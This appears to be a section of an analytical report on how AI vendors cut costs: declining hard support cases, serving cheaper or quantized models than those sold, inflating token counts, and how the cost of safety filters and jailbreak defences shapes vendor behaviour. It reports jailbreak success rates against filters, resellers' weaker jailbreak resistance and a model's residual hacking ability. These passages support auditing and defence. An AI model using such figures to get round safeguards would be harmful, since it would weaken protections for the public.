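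For buyers, the share of cases a vendor will handle can matter more than its price. Durr, in TechTarget's article, prefers a vendor that charges $2 per case and handles 70% of cases to one that charges $0.50 and handles 30%. If staff cost $5 per case, as above, the first vendor's customer spends $290 per 100 cases in total and the second's spends $365.

### Measured selection in job training and heart surgery

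Nobody appears to have independently measured cream-skimming by AI vendors. A study would have to send the same mixed set of cases to several vendors and record which cases each vendor declined, attempted and solved. Vendors publish averages instead. Intercom puts the average resolution rate of its agent, Fin, at 67% and reports that the rate has risen every month even as Fin takes on harder queries. Outsiders can't tell how much of that rise came from improvements to Fin and how much came from customers sending it different conversations or configuring it differently.

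Ellis and McGuire (1996) separated such causes in another service, psychiatric care, using patient records from New Hampshire's Medicaid programme, the public insurance for people on low incomes. A hospital's average cost per patient can change because it treats the same patients differently, takes different patients, or changes its share of the market. Their method distinguishes the first cause from the other two.

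One of the best-known tests of selection comes from American job-training centres. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, the federal government rewarded local centres according to how many trainees had jobs soon after the programme and how much they earned. A centre could score well by choosing people who would have found work anyway, a practice known as cream-skimming. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) found that centres did respond to the targets, and that the short-term measures were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to the programme's long-term effects on trainees. It also found that the gains or losses in efficiency from cream-skimming were small. Similarly, a support agent can be credited with a resolution for answering a question that the shopper could have answered in a minute from the shop's website, even though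 the agent has added little.

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards that showed surgeons' death rates for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked heart arteries. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere. After the report cards began, surgeons operated on healthier patients. Patients were better matched to hospitals, but treatment cost more overall and health outcomes worsened, especially for the sickest.

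The states had adjusted the death rates for how ill each patient was. Socha-Dietrich and Zweifel explain that adjusted payments cannot fully prevent selection because the doctor who examines the patient is likely to know more than the formula takes into account. The same reasoning applies to adjusted scores. An AI vendor may have a similar advantage over its customers if it has records of millions of earlier conversations.

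### How Waymo's operating area affects its safety record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and chooses where they go. Through June 2026, the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 that human drivers would have been involved in on the same areas' roads.

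Location could easily distort such a comparison. On surface streets, human drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). The national average is three times Boston's rate. A taxi that drove as well as the average Boston driver would therefore appear to cut fatal crashes by two-thirds when compared with the national average.

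To deal with this, Waymo compares its taxis only with passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and leaves out freeways. It then applies a method from *Dynamic Benchmarks*, by Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), who all worked at Waymo. They divided each county into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate in each. The benchmark is the average of these rates, weighted by the miles Waymo drives in each cell.

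Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its outskirts, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their citywide average is 3. A driverless fleet that keeps to the outskirts and has 2.5 crashes per million miles looks 17% safer than that average, but its crash rate is 25% higher than that of human drivers on the same streets. A fleet that does three-quarters of its driving in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of 5. If it had 4 crashes per million miles, its rate would be 33% above the citywide average but 20% below that benchmark.

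The adjustment showed that Waymo mostly drives in riskier places than the average driver, probably because people order taxis in busy districts. Chen and colleagues found that it raised the human benchmark by 10 to 47% in San Francisco and by 12 to 20% in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, depending on crash severity. In Los Angeles the change ranged from a 7% fall to a 34% rise. On this evidence, Waymo's record does not come from keeping to the safest streets within its cities.

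The 82% figure does not account for the time of day. This probably makes Waymo look worse, because its taxis do four times as large a share of their driving overnight as the average person does, and human crash rates are much higher at night. In a separate analysis of 127 million miles, Waymo compared its taxis with human drivers at the same location, day of the week and hour. It found 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, with more than half of that difference between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

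Waymo produced these comparisons itself, but it publishes data that outsiders can use to check them. The adjustment makes the comparison fair only for the kinds of driving that Waymo does. None of the cities in the data has much snow, for instance, so the record doesn't show how the taxis would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

### When declining a case is the safer choice

A careful operator may be right to stay out of the snow, and a support agent may be right to decline hard cases. The worked example assumed that a failed attempt did the buyer no harm. But 21 of the 30 hard attempts fail, and if each failure did more than $1.71 of damage, perhaps through a wrong refund or a lost customer, the buyer would be better off if the vendor handed those cases over. The vendor would decline them either way, because it loses 20 cents on each.

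The most developed argument for deliberately declining some cases comes from medicine. An algorithm that learns from patient records may work well for most people but badly for groups that are rare in those records. *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) compares three responses: delaying the algorithm until it works for everyone, releasing it to everyone at once, or releasing it only to the groups for whom it works well. The paper argues that the last option is sometimes right.

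Vandersluis and Savulescu's simpler case is a tool that predicts how breast cancer patients will fare under different treatments. Researchers at the University of Cambridge built it from the records of almost a million women and left men out. About one man gets breast cancer for every hundred women, so data on men are scarce, and biological differences make it risky to apply findings from women to men. Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that women had an urgent claim to the tool and that leaving men out made no man worse off. Including men could have led to bad predictions for them, and perhaps less accurate ones for women too. Withholding the tool from everyone would have harmed many people without helping men.

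Melanoma, a skin cancer, is a harder case because the people a developer might exclude have suffered historic injustice. In 2021 Google released its DermAssist app in Europe to people of all skin tones. Only 46 of the 16,530 samples used to train the underlying model came from people with the darkest type of skin. Vandersluis and Savulescu did not have enough public information to judge whether the app harmed anyone. They ask what Google should have done if the app helped light-skinned patients and harmed dark-skinned ones. Releasing it to everyone would sacrifice one group for another, and delaying it would deny a benefit to people doctors could already help. They conclude that there would be a strong case for offering it only to light-skinned patients while Google urgently gathered more data.

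That conclusion holds only if developers are open about whom they exclude and why, and if the excluded patients get easier access to human doctors. If the app merely sent more dark-skinned patients to a specialist unnecessarily, and some of them got effective treatment as a result, it might still do them more good than harm. In that case, Google should offer it to everyone, with accurate figures on its reliability for each group.

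One objection is that people who are already worse off should not have to wait longest. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept that such people deserve priority but, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, hold that a large enough benefit to others can outweigh it. They argue that a critic who rejects this would also have to withhold the breast cancer tool from women until it worked for men.

A more practical objection is that if companies may release a version for the majority and promise the rest later, they may spend even less on minorities from the start. To guard against this, the two philosophers want regulators to check that there is a good scientific reason for the exclusion and that the developer keeps to its plan for ending it. They also note that Google, then worth about $1.5 trillion, could presumably afford to collect better data, whereas the Cambridge researchers had a very small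 budget. A large vendor may therefore have a weaker excuse for excluding minorities than a university does.

*Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare* (Feldblyum Le Blevennec, 2025) argues that patients excluded from AI care can still be harmed by its use on others. As algorithms take over most of the work, doctors may gradually lose the expertise that people with rare diseases still depend on. The same could happen outside medicine. A retailer that dismisses most of its support staff because an agent handles the easy 70% of requests has fewer experienced people left for the other 30%.

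Exclusion can also miss some of the people for whom a model fails, because they do not always belong to an obvious group such as men or the elderly. *Generalization* (Goetz, Seedat, Vandersluis and colleagues, 2024) describes software that estimates how uncertain a prediction is or flags patients unlike those in the training data. But this software can fail on the same unusual patients as the model it is meant to check. The paper recommends keeping a human involved wherever the result directly affects a patient, and sending excluded patients to an expert clinician so that they receive an equivalent standard of care.

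### A test for caution

A cautious vendor and a cream-skimming one may refuse the same cases, so a buyer learns little from the refusals alone. The buyer can learn more by asking what the vendor would do if those cases paid better. At $2 per result, the support vendor in the worked example would earn 10 cents on each hard case instead of losing 20 cents. If the vendor now accepts those cases and handles them as before, it was refusing them over money, because the risk to customers hasn't changed. If it still refuses them, caution is the more likely reason. A vendor might also accept them because the higher price pays for a better model or a human reviewer, so the buyer has to check whether the failure rate fell.

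The buyer can also check whether the vendor turns away some cases that are profitable but dangerous, as a cautious vendor should. An example is a question about drug doses that the vendor's agent can answer cheaply but often gets wrong. If every category the vendor declines loses money, the buyer has reason to be suspicious.

The buyer should then find out what happens to the people turned away. The conditions that Vandersluis and Savulescu set for medicine apply fairly well here. The vendor should have evidence that it handles the declined cases badly, tell the buyer which cases it declines, and pass them promptly to someone who can handle them at least as well. If more data or work could fix the weakness, the vendor should have a dated plan for fixing it. If the vendor meets these conditions, the buyer need not mind that it may also be saving money by declining cases.

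To check this, the buyer needs a record of every case that arrived, including those the vendor declined. The buyer's own staff can then take a random sample of the declined cases and judge how hard they were.

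## Serving a cheaper model than the one sold

A vendor that accepts every case can still cut its costs by answering with a cheaper model than the one the buyer ordered.

### When substitution pays

Model substitution saves the vendor a little on every request but puts its future business at risk. It is profitable when

saving per request > chance of detection per request × future profit lost.

Suppose a host sells access to a large open-weight model but can save 0.2 cents per request by answering with a smaller one. If a buyer sends 50,000 requests a month, the host can save $100 a month. If the host expects another $2,000 in profit from this buyer, which it would lose if caught, substitution is profitable as long as the chance of getting caught is below about 5% a month, or one in a million per request. If the buyer would also publish its findings, costing the host $200,000 in profit from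 other customers, the chance has to be below about 0.05% a month.

As with other hidden cost cuts, a reseller that may soon close has the least to lose from being caught. But if buyers never test the model they receive, there is almost no chance of catching any vendor, so even a vendor's valuable reputation gives them little protection.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a vendor may also substitute another version of a model because the one it sold is overloaded. This saves the vendor the cost of spare capacity, but the buyer still doesn't get what it paid for.

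### What a vendor can swap

The simplest swap is to serve a smaller model. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 family includes models with 405 billion and 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the larger model needs 810 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one needs 140, so the smaller one can run on far fewer chips.

A vendor can also quantize a model more heavily, which often has only small effects. Cai and colleagues compared several models with 8-bit versions of themselves. On a test of general knowledge, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 78.2% at its original precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. The 8-billion-parameter version's score on mathematics fell more, from 20% to 15%. Quantization may also affect which harmful requests a model refuses. Quantization counts as substitution only if the buyer paid for a more precise version, and many hosts state the precision they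 use.

A vendor that charges a flat fee can also save money by running the right model but making it reason less before answering.

Finally, a vendor can send only some requests to a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this "routing dilution", as distinct from replacing the model for all requests. If the cheaper model costs a tenth as much to run and answers one request in ten, the vendor saves 9% of its serving costs, and nine answers in ten still come from the model the buyer paid for.

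### How a buyer can test an endpoint

Asking a model to identify itself reveals little. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually name their family or developer, but correctly stated their size or precision less than 5% of the time. Benchmark scores can expose a much weaker substitute, but a quantized model may score almost the same as the original.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) proposed comparing many answers at once, because a model usually gives varied answers to the same prompt. They test whether the endpoint's answers vary in the same way as those of the model the buyer paid for. Their test has four steps.

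1. The buyer collects samples from the endpoint. In the basic version, the model continues 25 short passages from Wikipedia, about ten times each, in up to 50 tokens.
2. The buyer collects the same number of samples from a trusted reference, using the same prompts and settings. For an open-weight model, the reference is the published weights, which the buyer runs on its own or rented chips. To check a reseller of a closed model, the buyer can use the developer's own endpoint.
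3. The buyer measures how similar the samples are. For each pair of continuations of the same passage, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then calculates

   difference = average match within the endpoint's samples + average match within the reference samples − 2 × average match between the two.

4. The buyer checks whether chance could explain the difference. One way is to shuffle the two sets together, split them at random and recalculate, many times over. If random splits hardly ever produce so large a difference, the endpoint and the reference are probably not the same.

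Suppose two continuations from the same source match at 12 positions on average, but one from the endpoint and one from the reference match at only 9. The difference is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the endpoint and the reference used the same model, their continuations would also match at about 12 positions, and the difference would be close to zero. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give a difference of 6 or more, the buyer has good evidence that something has changed.

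The power of such a test is the chance that it catches an altered model. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, the median power was 77.4% against models altered by quantization or by watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test nearly always caught a swap between different model families, and it caught a swap between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 about 75% of the time.

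### The 2024 audit of Llama endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold access to Llama models. A host could reasonably run these models at 16 or 32 bits, so the researchers flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both versions. They repeated each test on ten sets of samples and flagged the endpoint only if it failed at least half. Testing the most expensive endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than $1.

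They flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, one of Fireworks' four and one of Replicate's two. All 13 endpoints at Microsoft's Azure, DeepInfra, Together and Anyscale passed. Liang co-founded Together, as the paper discloses. Only Fireworks and Together had told customers about cost-saving techniques that could change a model's answers.

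A flag means the answers differed from the reference, not necessarily that they were worse. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model. But Perplexity's answers were also unusually similar to one another, which could happen with the correct model if a setting reduced randomness. On a coding test, endpoints that were further apart tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate. The results are more than two years old, and hosts have since replaced most of their models and software.

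### Why answers alone are weak evidence

Cai and colleagues were less optimistic about Model Equality Testing. In their trials with smaller models, it usually detected an 8-bit version only about 5% of the time, which is how often they had set it to flag an endpoint serving the advertised model by mistake. It worked better on larger models when the 8-bit version answered every request, but the detection rate fell to about 5% when that version answered only one request in five.

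The researchers also trained programs to tell a model's writing from that of its 8-bit quantized version. The programs were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than chance. The same kind of program can tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, so they failed here because quantization changes the text so little.

Cheating is harder to detect because the same model can give different answers on different hosts, even when they are honest. Cai and colleagues set models to choose the most probable token at every step, which should produce the same answer each time. Across 100 prompts, the hosts' answers never exactly matched those the researchers got by running the same model on their own machines, probably because of differences in chips and software, so a buyer who demanded an exact match would accuse every host of cheating.

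A vendor can provide stronger evidence by returning log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each token. A buyer with a reference copy of the model can use them to detect much smaller changes. But many vendors withhold them or return only a few, and the values vary slightly between machines. Cai and colleagues found no software test that works reliably against a vendor determined to avoid detection. They consider hardware that can certify which model it is running to be the most robust solution.

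Hosts can choose different randomness settings, discourage repetition or add their own standard instructions, all without changing the model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adjusted Model Equality Testing to tolerate such choices, and found that the test then had no power to detect a vendor that used another model for 10% of 200 requests. The paper's own method runs the claimed model locally and measures how improbable each answer is under that model. A host's settings tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, so the method first corrects for a shared shift. It then counts the answers that still look very improbable, which another model may have written.

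With 200 requests, this method caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. The requests cost less than 16 cents per audit. But the method almost never caught the substitution in one combination, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. It also failed to flag 4-bit endpoints when answers were short, so it is better at catching a different model than a quantized version of the same one.

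The method rarely flagged any of 26 ordinary endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts. This is consistent with Mei and colleagues' assumption that these endpoints were honest, and is mild evidence that crude swaps are uncommon among established hosts.

### Resellers of GPT-5 and Gemini

The evidence against unofficial resellers is stronger. OpenAI and some other developers don't sell access in certain countries, including China and Russia, and resellers fill the gap. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services by searching the code that researchers publish with their papers. They found 187 papers that had used the services, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Fifteen of the 17 services belonged to individuals who gave no verifiable identity, and four have since closed, which suggests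 that sellers like these have little future profit to lose.

Zhang and colleagues tested three of the resellers in depth between September and December 2025. They chose popular services that were open to the public and sold all eight models they wanted to test, which gave them 24 endpoints. To identify the model behind each endpoint, they sent it a fixed set of questions and found the known model whose answers were most similar. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched the wrong model, and another three matched the right one less closely than they should have.

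| Model sold | Best match at reseller A | Best match at reseller E | Best match at reseller H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Correct | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Correct |
| GPT-5-mini | Correct | Correct | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Correct | Correct | Correct |
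| DeepSeek Chat | DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | Correct | Gemma 2 9B |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | DeepSeek Chat | Correct | DeepSeek Chat |

Errors in the check are unlikely to explain all of this. When the researchers ran it on endpoints whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones, so it should wrongly flag about one in a group of 24 honest endpoints. They also ran a separate test, Model Equality Testing, which found differences from the official endpoints in 40 of 66 comparisons.

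Only six of the 11 mismatches in the table point to a weaker model, such as the small open-weight GLM-4-9B in place of GPT-5. The other five point to a larger, newer or differently dated model from the same developer, which is hard to explain as cost-cutting. Even the GPT-5 cases are puzzling, because the two endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 in a mathematics competition, a much smaller gap than expected for so small a model. The check may have named the wrong substitute, or the resellers may have used different models for different requests.

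The largest drop in quality was at endpoints that passed the identity check. Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoint answered 83.82% of questions from the American medical licensing exam correctly, while the three resellers' versions averaged 36.95%. On a test of legal reasoning, the resellers' versions scored 40 to 43 percentage points below the official endpoint. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have used the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off, but they could not confirm this.

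The endpoints also responded differently to harmful requests. Under one jailbreak method, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. Under another, one reseller's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04, twice the official model's score. Researchers who test a model's safety through a reseller may therefore understate or overstate the risk from the official model.

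Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between a reseller's price and its loss of accuracy, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule one out. They stress that their tests cannot prove which model a reseller runs or whether it meant to deceive anyone, and they do not extend the results to the 14 services they did not test in depth.

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) found similar variation when they tested ten commercial gateways, which offer models from several developers through one account. Their method recognised 97% of answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 endpoint as GPT-5. Across the nine gateways that sold GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%, with five at 89% or above.

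Lin and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o could remember details from earlier in a long conversation. The official endpoint passed all 15 checks, while one gateway passed only 6. The researchers couldn't tell from the answers alone whether that gateway used a weaker model or saved tokens by dropping the start of the conversation.

### Honest errors that look like cheating

A host can also degrade a model by accident. Many hosts sell access to Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi models. The company's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* says that the quality of Kimi K2 varies between hosts and that buyers have no easy way to check it. Moonshot released a free test that measures how well each host's version makes "tool calls", the structured commands an agent uses to operate other software.

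Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the strange benchmark scores that users reported to incorrect randomness settings. Moonshot began enforcing the correct settings on its own endpoint, then compared other hosts with that endpoint and found widespread differences in quality.

Moonshot AI now offers a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier. It first checks that an endpoint enforces the right settings, then tests the endpoint on images, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The long answers can reveal damage from quantization that shorter tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, so a host that wants to save money has a reason to skip it. The company plans to publish a ranking of vendors, and it has an interest in the outcome because it competes with them and advertises its own endpoint as more reliable.

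vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how badly an honest setup can fail. vLLM is free software for running language models. One of its users ran Kimi K2 on it and applied Moonshot's tool-call test. Moonshot's own endpoint had produced 1,286 valid tool calls and no invalid ones. The vLLM version produced 218. A buyer who saw only those two numbers might well have concluded that the host had substituted a much weaker model.

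The weights were correct, and the user traced most of the failures to three faults in how vLLM and Kimi's software worked together:

- vLLM left out a marker telling the model that it was its turn to reply. As a security measure, vLLM passes on only the options that a model's software explicitly declares, and Kimi's had not declared this one.
- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM stored it in a different format. Kimi's software then inserted a line of computer code into the conversation.
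- vLLM rejected some usable tool calls because their labels did not exactly follow Kimi's format.

After Moonshot corrected its software, valid calls rose to about 4.4 times the original number. More than 300 calls were still invalid, partly because vLLM, unlike Moonshot's own endpoint, didn't prevent the model from calling unavailable tools. These mistakes were software errors, and nobody had saved money by making them.

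When a vendor fails a test, the buyer should therefore ask about its settings and software before accusing it of fraud. But if the vendor can't fix the poor answers, the buyer has the same reason to switch whether or not there was fraud.

### When a lower price per token costs more

Even if a host states that it uses a quantized model, the buyer may not know how much the lower precision will reduce accuracy. *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, an audit from August 2026, compared three endpoints for GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Z.AI's own endpoint ran the model at 8 bits, while DeepInfra's and Parasail's ran it at 4 bits. Each endpoint attempted 30 hard mathematics problems three times. Z.AI's endpoint was correct in 88 of its 90 attempts, DeepInfra's in 82 and Parasail's in 85.

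The audit made the same comparison for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which DeepSeek trained to run at 4 bits. The table gives each host's prices relative to DeepSeek's own endpoint.

| Model and host | Listed price per output token | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2, DeepInfra | 32% lower | 11% higher |
| GLM 5.2, Parasail | Same | 40% higher |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepInfra | 36% lower | 33% lower |
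| DeepSeek V4 Flash, AtlasCloud | Same | 15% higher |

The cost per solved problem is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens per attempt, divided by the share of attempts that succeed. For GLM 5.2, DeepInfra charged 0.68 times Z.AI's price per token, but the results imply that it used about 1.5 times as many tokens per attempt. It also needed 1.07 times as many attempts per solution. Together, these differences made its cost per solved problem about 1.11 times Z.AI's.

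Most of the extra tokens came from a few responses that reached the limit of 65,536 tokens without giving an answer, and the buyer still had to pay for them. A typical response from the 4-bit endpoints was only 6 to 7% longer than Z.AI's. At Parasail, two of the responses that hit the limit accounted for 27% of the spending. Without them, Parasail's average cost per request would have been almost the same as Z.AI's.

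The exact percentages therefore depend on a few answers. The 4-bit GLM endpoints produced five runaways in 180 attempts and Z.AI's produced none in 90, a difference that could be due to chance. The choice of problems also favoured Z.AI, because the audit used only problems that Z.AI's endpoint had already solved once. That endpoint ran away on 4 of the 45 candidate problems during the selection. The audit shows that a discount per token can disappear when a buyer counts the cost of finished work, but it is too small to show how often this happens.

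Other evidence suggests that the 4-bit versions of GLM 5.2 behaved differently. Both failed Model Equality Testing against Z.AI's endpoint, while the 4-bit versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash passed. Another host, Umans, tried a 4-bit GLM 5.2 for four days in June. The 4-bit version cut the memory needed for each copy from 744 to 420 gigabytes, but Umans withdrew it after users reported that its reasoning broke down in long conversations.

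Standard measures can hide such problems. The chipmaker Nvidia reports that its 4-bit version of GLM 5.2 loses at most 0.81 percentage points on any of five benchmarks, but those scores don't include how many tokens the model uses. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, calculates the cost of a completed task, but gives one figure per model rather than one per host. A buyer choosing between hosts has to measure that cost on its own work.

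### Charging for more tokens

A vendor that bills by the token can also profit by reporting more tokens than the model produced. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a moral hazard. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". If the vendor reports four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", it doubles the charge without changing the text. The researchers propose charging by the character, which any buyer can count. Paying for results would also remove the reason to inflate the count.

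Audits have found little sign of such miscounting. The GLM audit recounted the tokens in every answer and found that the billed counts were right at all six endpoints. Lin and colleagues tested ten gateways, and eight charged exactly what their published prices and reported token counts implied for GPT-4o. The other two overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%.

A vendor can count honestly and still earn more by making the model do more work than the buyer needs. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a vendor that can offer 70% accuracy with light reasoning, at a cost of 25 cents, or 90% with heavy reasoning, at a cost of $1. It charges 25% above cost either way. If each percentage point of accuracy is worth 2 cents to the buyer, light reasoning creates a combined gain of $1.15 for buyer and vendor, and heavy reasoning only 80 cents. But the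 vendor earns 25 cents from heavy reasoning and 6 cents from light, so it chooses heavy reasoning unless a rival offers the buyer a better deal. In experiments with real models, such choices made the market up to 19% less efficient than it could have been.

The vendor could also secretly instruct the model to write longer answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*. The buyer sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with a request for more detail. That request normally makes the answer much longer, but it adds little if the vendor has already told the model to write at length. In September 2026 they reported that 7 of 15 services failed the test.

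Chen and colleagues caution that a failure does not prove that a vendor inflated its answers on purpose. None of the four services selling GPT-4o-mini failed, while seven of the ten selling GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 models did. The researchers had tuned the test on open-weight models, and the newer OpenAI models may respond differently to a request for more detail, which could explain these failures. A buyer could check this by running the same test on OpenAI's own endpoint.

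## What safeguards cost and how cheaper serving can weaken them

A vendor that serves exactly the model it advertised can still save money by reducing safeguards, which take staff time and computing power, drive away some customers, and sometimes make a model less capable. A vendor may also weaken a safeguard without meaning to, because the methods that make a model cheaper to run can change which requests it refuses.

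### What a vendor pays for safety

The main cost of testing is labour. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past the second version of Anthropic's misuse filter, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. At an assumed $100 an hour, that comes to about $170,000. This sum doesn't depend on the number of customers, so it is a greater burden for small vendors. It works out to $170 per customer for a vendor with a thousand customers and 17 cents for one with a million. Testing also delays a release, which may matter more than the wages to a vendor racing its rivals.

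The cost of staff review grows with traffic. Published figures are hard to find, but the support agent from the earlier example gives a sense of scale. It made a profit of $43 on every 100 cases, before any review. If checking a conversation takes three minutes of a $20-an-hour employee's time, each check costs $1. Checking one conversation in twenty reduces the profit to $38. If the vendor checks one in a hundred instead, the profit is $42, which is more than 10% higher.

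A model that refuses too readily also loses customers. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, the company's first open-weight model. In the company's own tests, Beam refused or steered away from 88.9% of harmful requests but complied with only 81.5% of harmless ones. The harmless requests presumably touched on sensitive subjects, so refusals should be much rarer in ordinary use.

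### How Anthropic made its filters cheaper

The best cost figures are for filters. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" are programs that check requests and answers against a written set of rules about what its models may help with. The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or by about 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant, according to a summary of the same name on Anthropic's website.

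If a vendor charges $1 for work that costs 80 cents to serve, the filter's 23.7% overhead adds 19 cents and cuts the profit from 20 cents to 1 cent. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who also work at Anthropic, acknowledged that the computing cost and the refusals had made the first version less practical to deploy. They developed the replacement in three steps. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions about weapons. The two middle figures for computing are estimates based on the cost ratios in the paper.

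| Filter | Extra computing | Serious failures per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 23.7% | 19 |
| One filter that reads request and answer together | About 36% | 9 |
| A small filter, then a larger one | About 7% | 9 |
| A probe inside the model, then a larger filter | About 1% | 5 |

Reading the request and the answer together made the filter harder to fool, but about 50% more expensive than the first version. The researchers then put a smaller filter in front, which cost about a third as much to run and passed about 10% of traffic on to the larger one. The average cost per request was therefore about 43% (1/3 + 1/10) of the cost of running the larger filter on everything. A newer model and better software reduced the cost further.

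In the last step, they replaced the small filter with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces while writing an answer, so it costs almost nothing to run. In a month of real traffic, the final system refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

Testers found only one serious failure in the final system and two in the one-filter version, so the differences between the last three rows could be due to chance. The drop in cost is much clearer. In the example above, the final system would add less than one cent to the 80 cents. Anthropic calculated the 1% overhead for Claude Opus 4, an expensive model. The overhead would probably be a larger share of a cheaper model's cost.

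Filtering has therefore become much cheaper, at least for a developer with Anthropic's expertise. A reseller of a closed model cannot build such a probe because it has no access to the model's internal numbers. Staff review has not become cheaper in the same way, so it looks more expensive as other costs fall. If reviews average 5 cents per conversation, they cost a quarter as much as serving when serving costs 20 cents, and two and a half times as much when serving costs 2 cents. A vendor in a price war may therefore try to cut review costs next.

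### The hacking ability that Moonshot removed

A filter protects only the endpoints that use it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a filter, so the developer has to build some of the safety into the model itself. Moonshot AI tried to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026.

During development, Moonshot's new Kimi model became better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. The company removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that the company said it wanted to avoid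 releasing weights that would push cyber capability beyond the existing frontier.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. In the test, each model had to exploit real software flaws in a controlled setting. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's results, including those for the previous Kimi model and a rival from DeepSeek.

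| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (previous model) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, and the released model is still capable at hacking.

Outsiders cannot tell how much useful ability Moonshot gave up by making the cuts, because its comparison of the model with and without them measured hacking, not ordinary coding. The released model remains competitive, scoring 65.7% on a test of AI coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But a security firm that wants a model to look for flaws in its own software has some reason to prefer DeepSeek's. Maier points out that comparisons like Moonshot's are rare and that other developers could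 be asked for the same.

### When nobody decides to lower safety

A host can offer less protection than the developer without changing the model. Agarwal (2026), of Anzen Research, ran the same safety tests on Kimi K3 at two endpoints. The developer, Moonshot, filtered requests at its own endpoint, while another company ran the official weights with no filter. The results differed materially. It is unclear how much of the difference came from the filter, because the model also reasoned before answering at Moonshot's endpoint but not at the other. Either way, a buyer using one endpoint could not have relied on results from the other.

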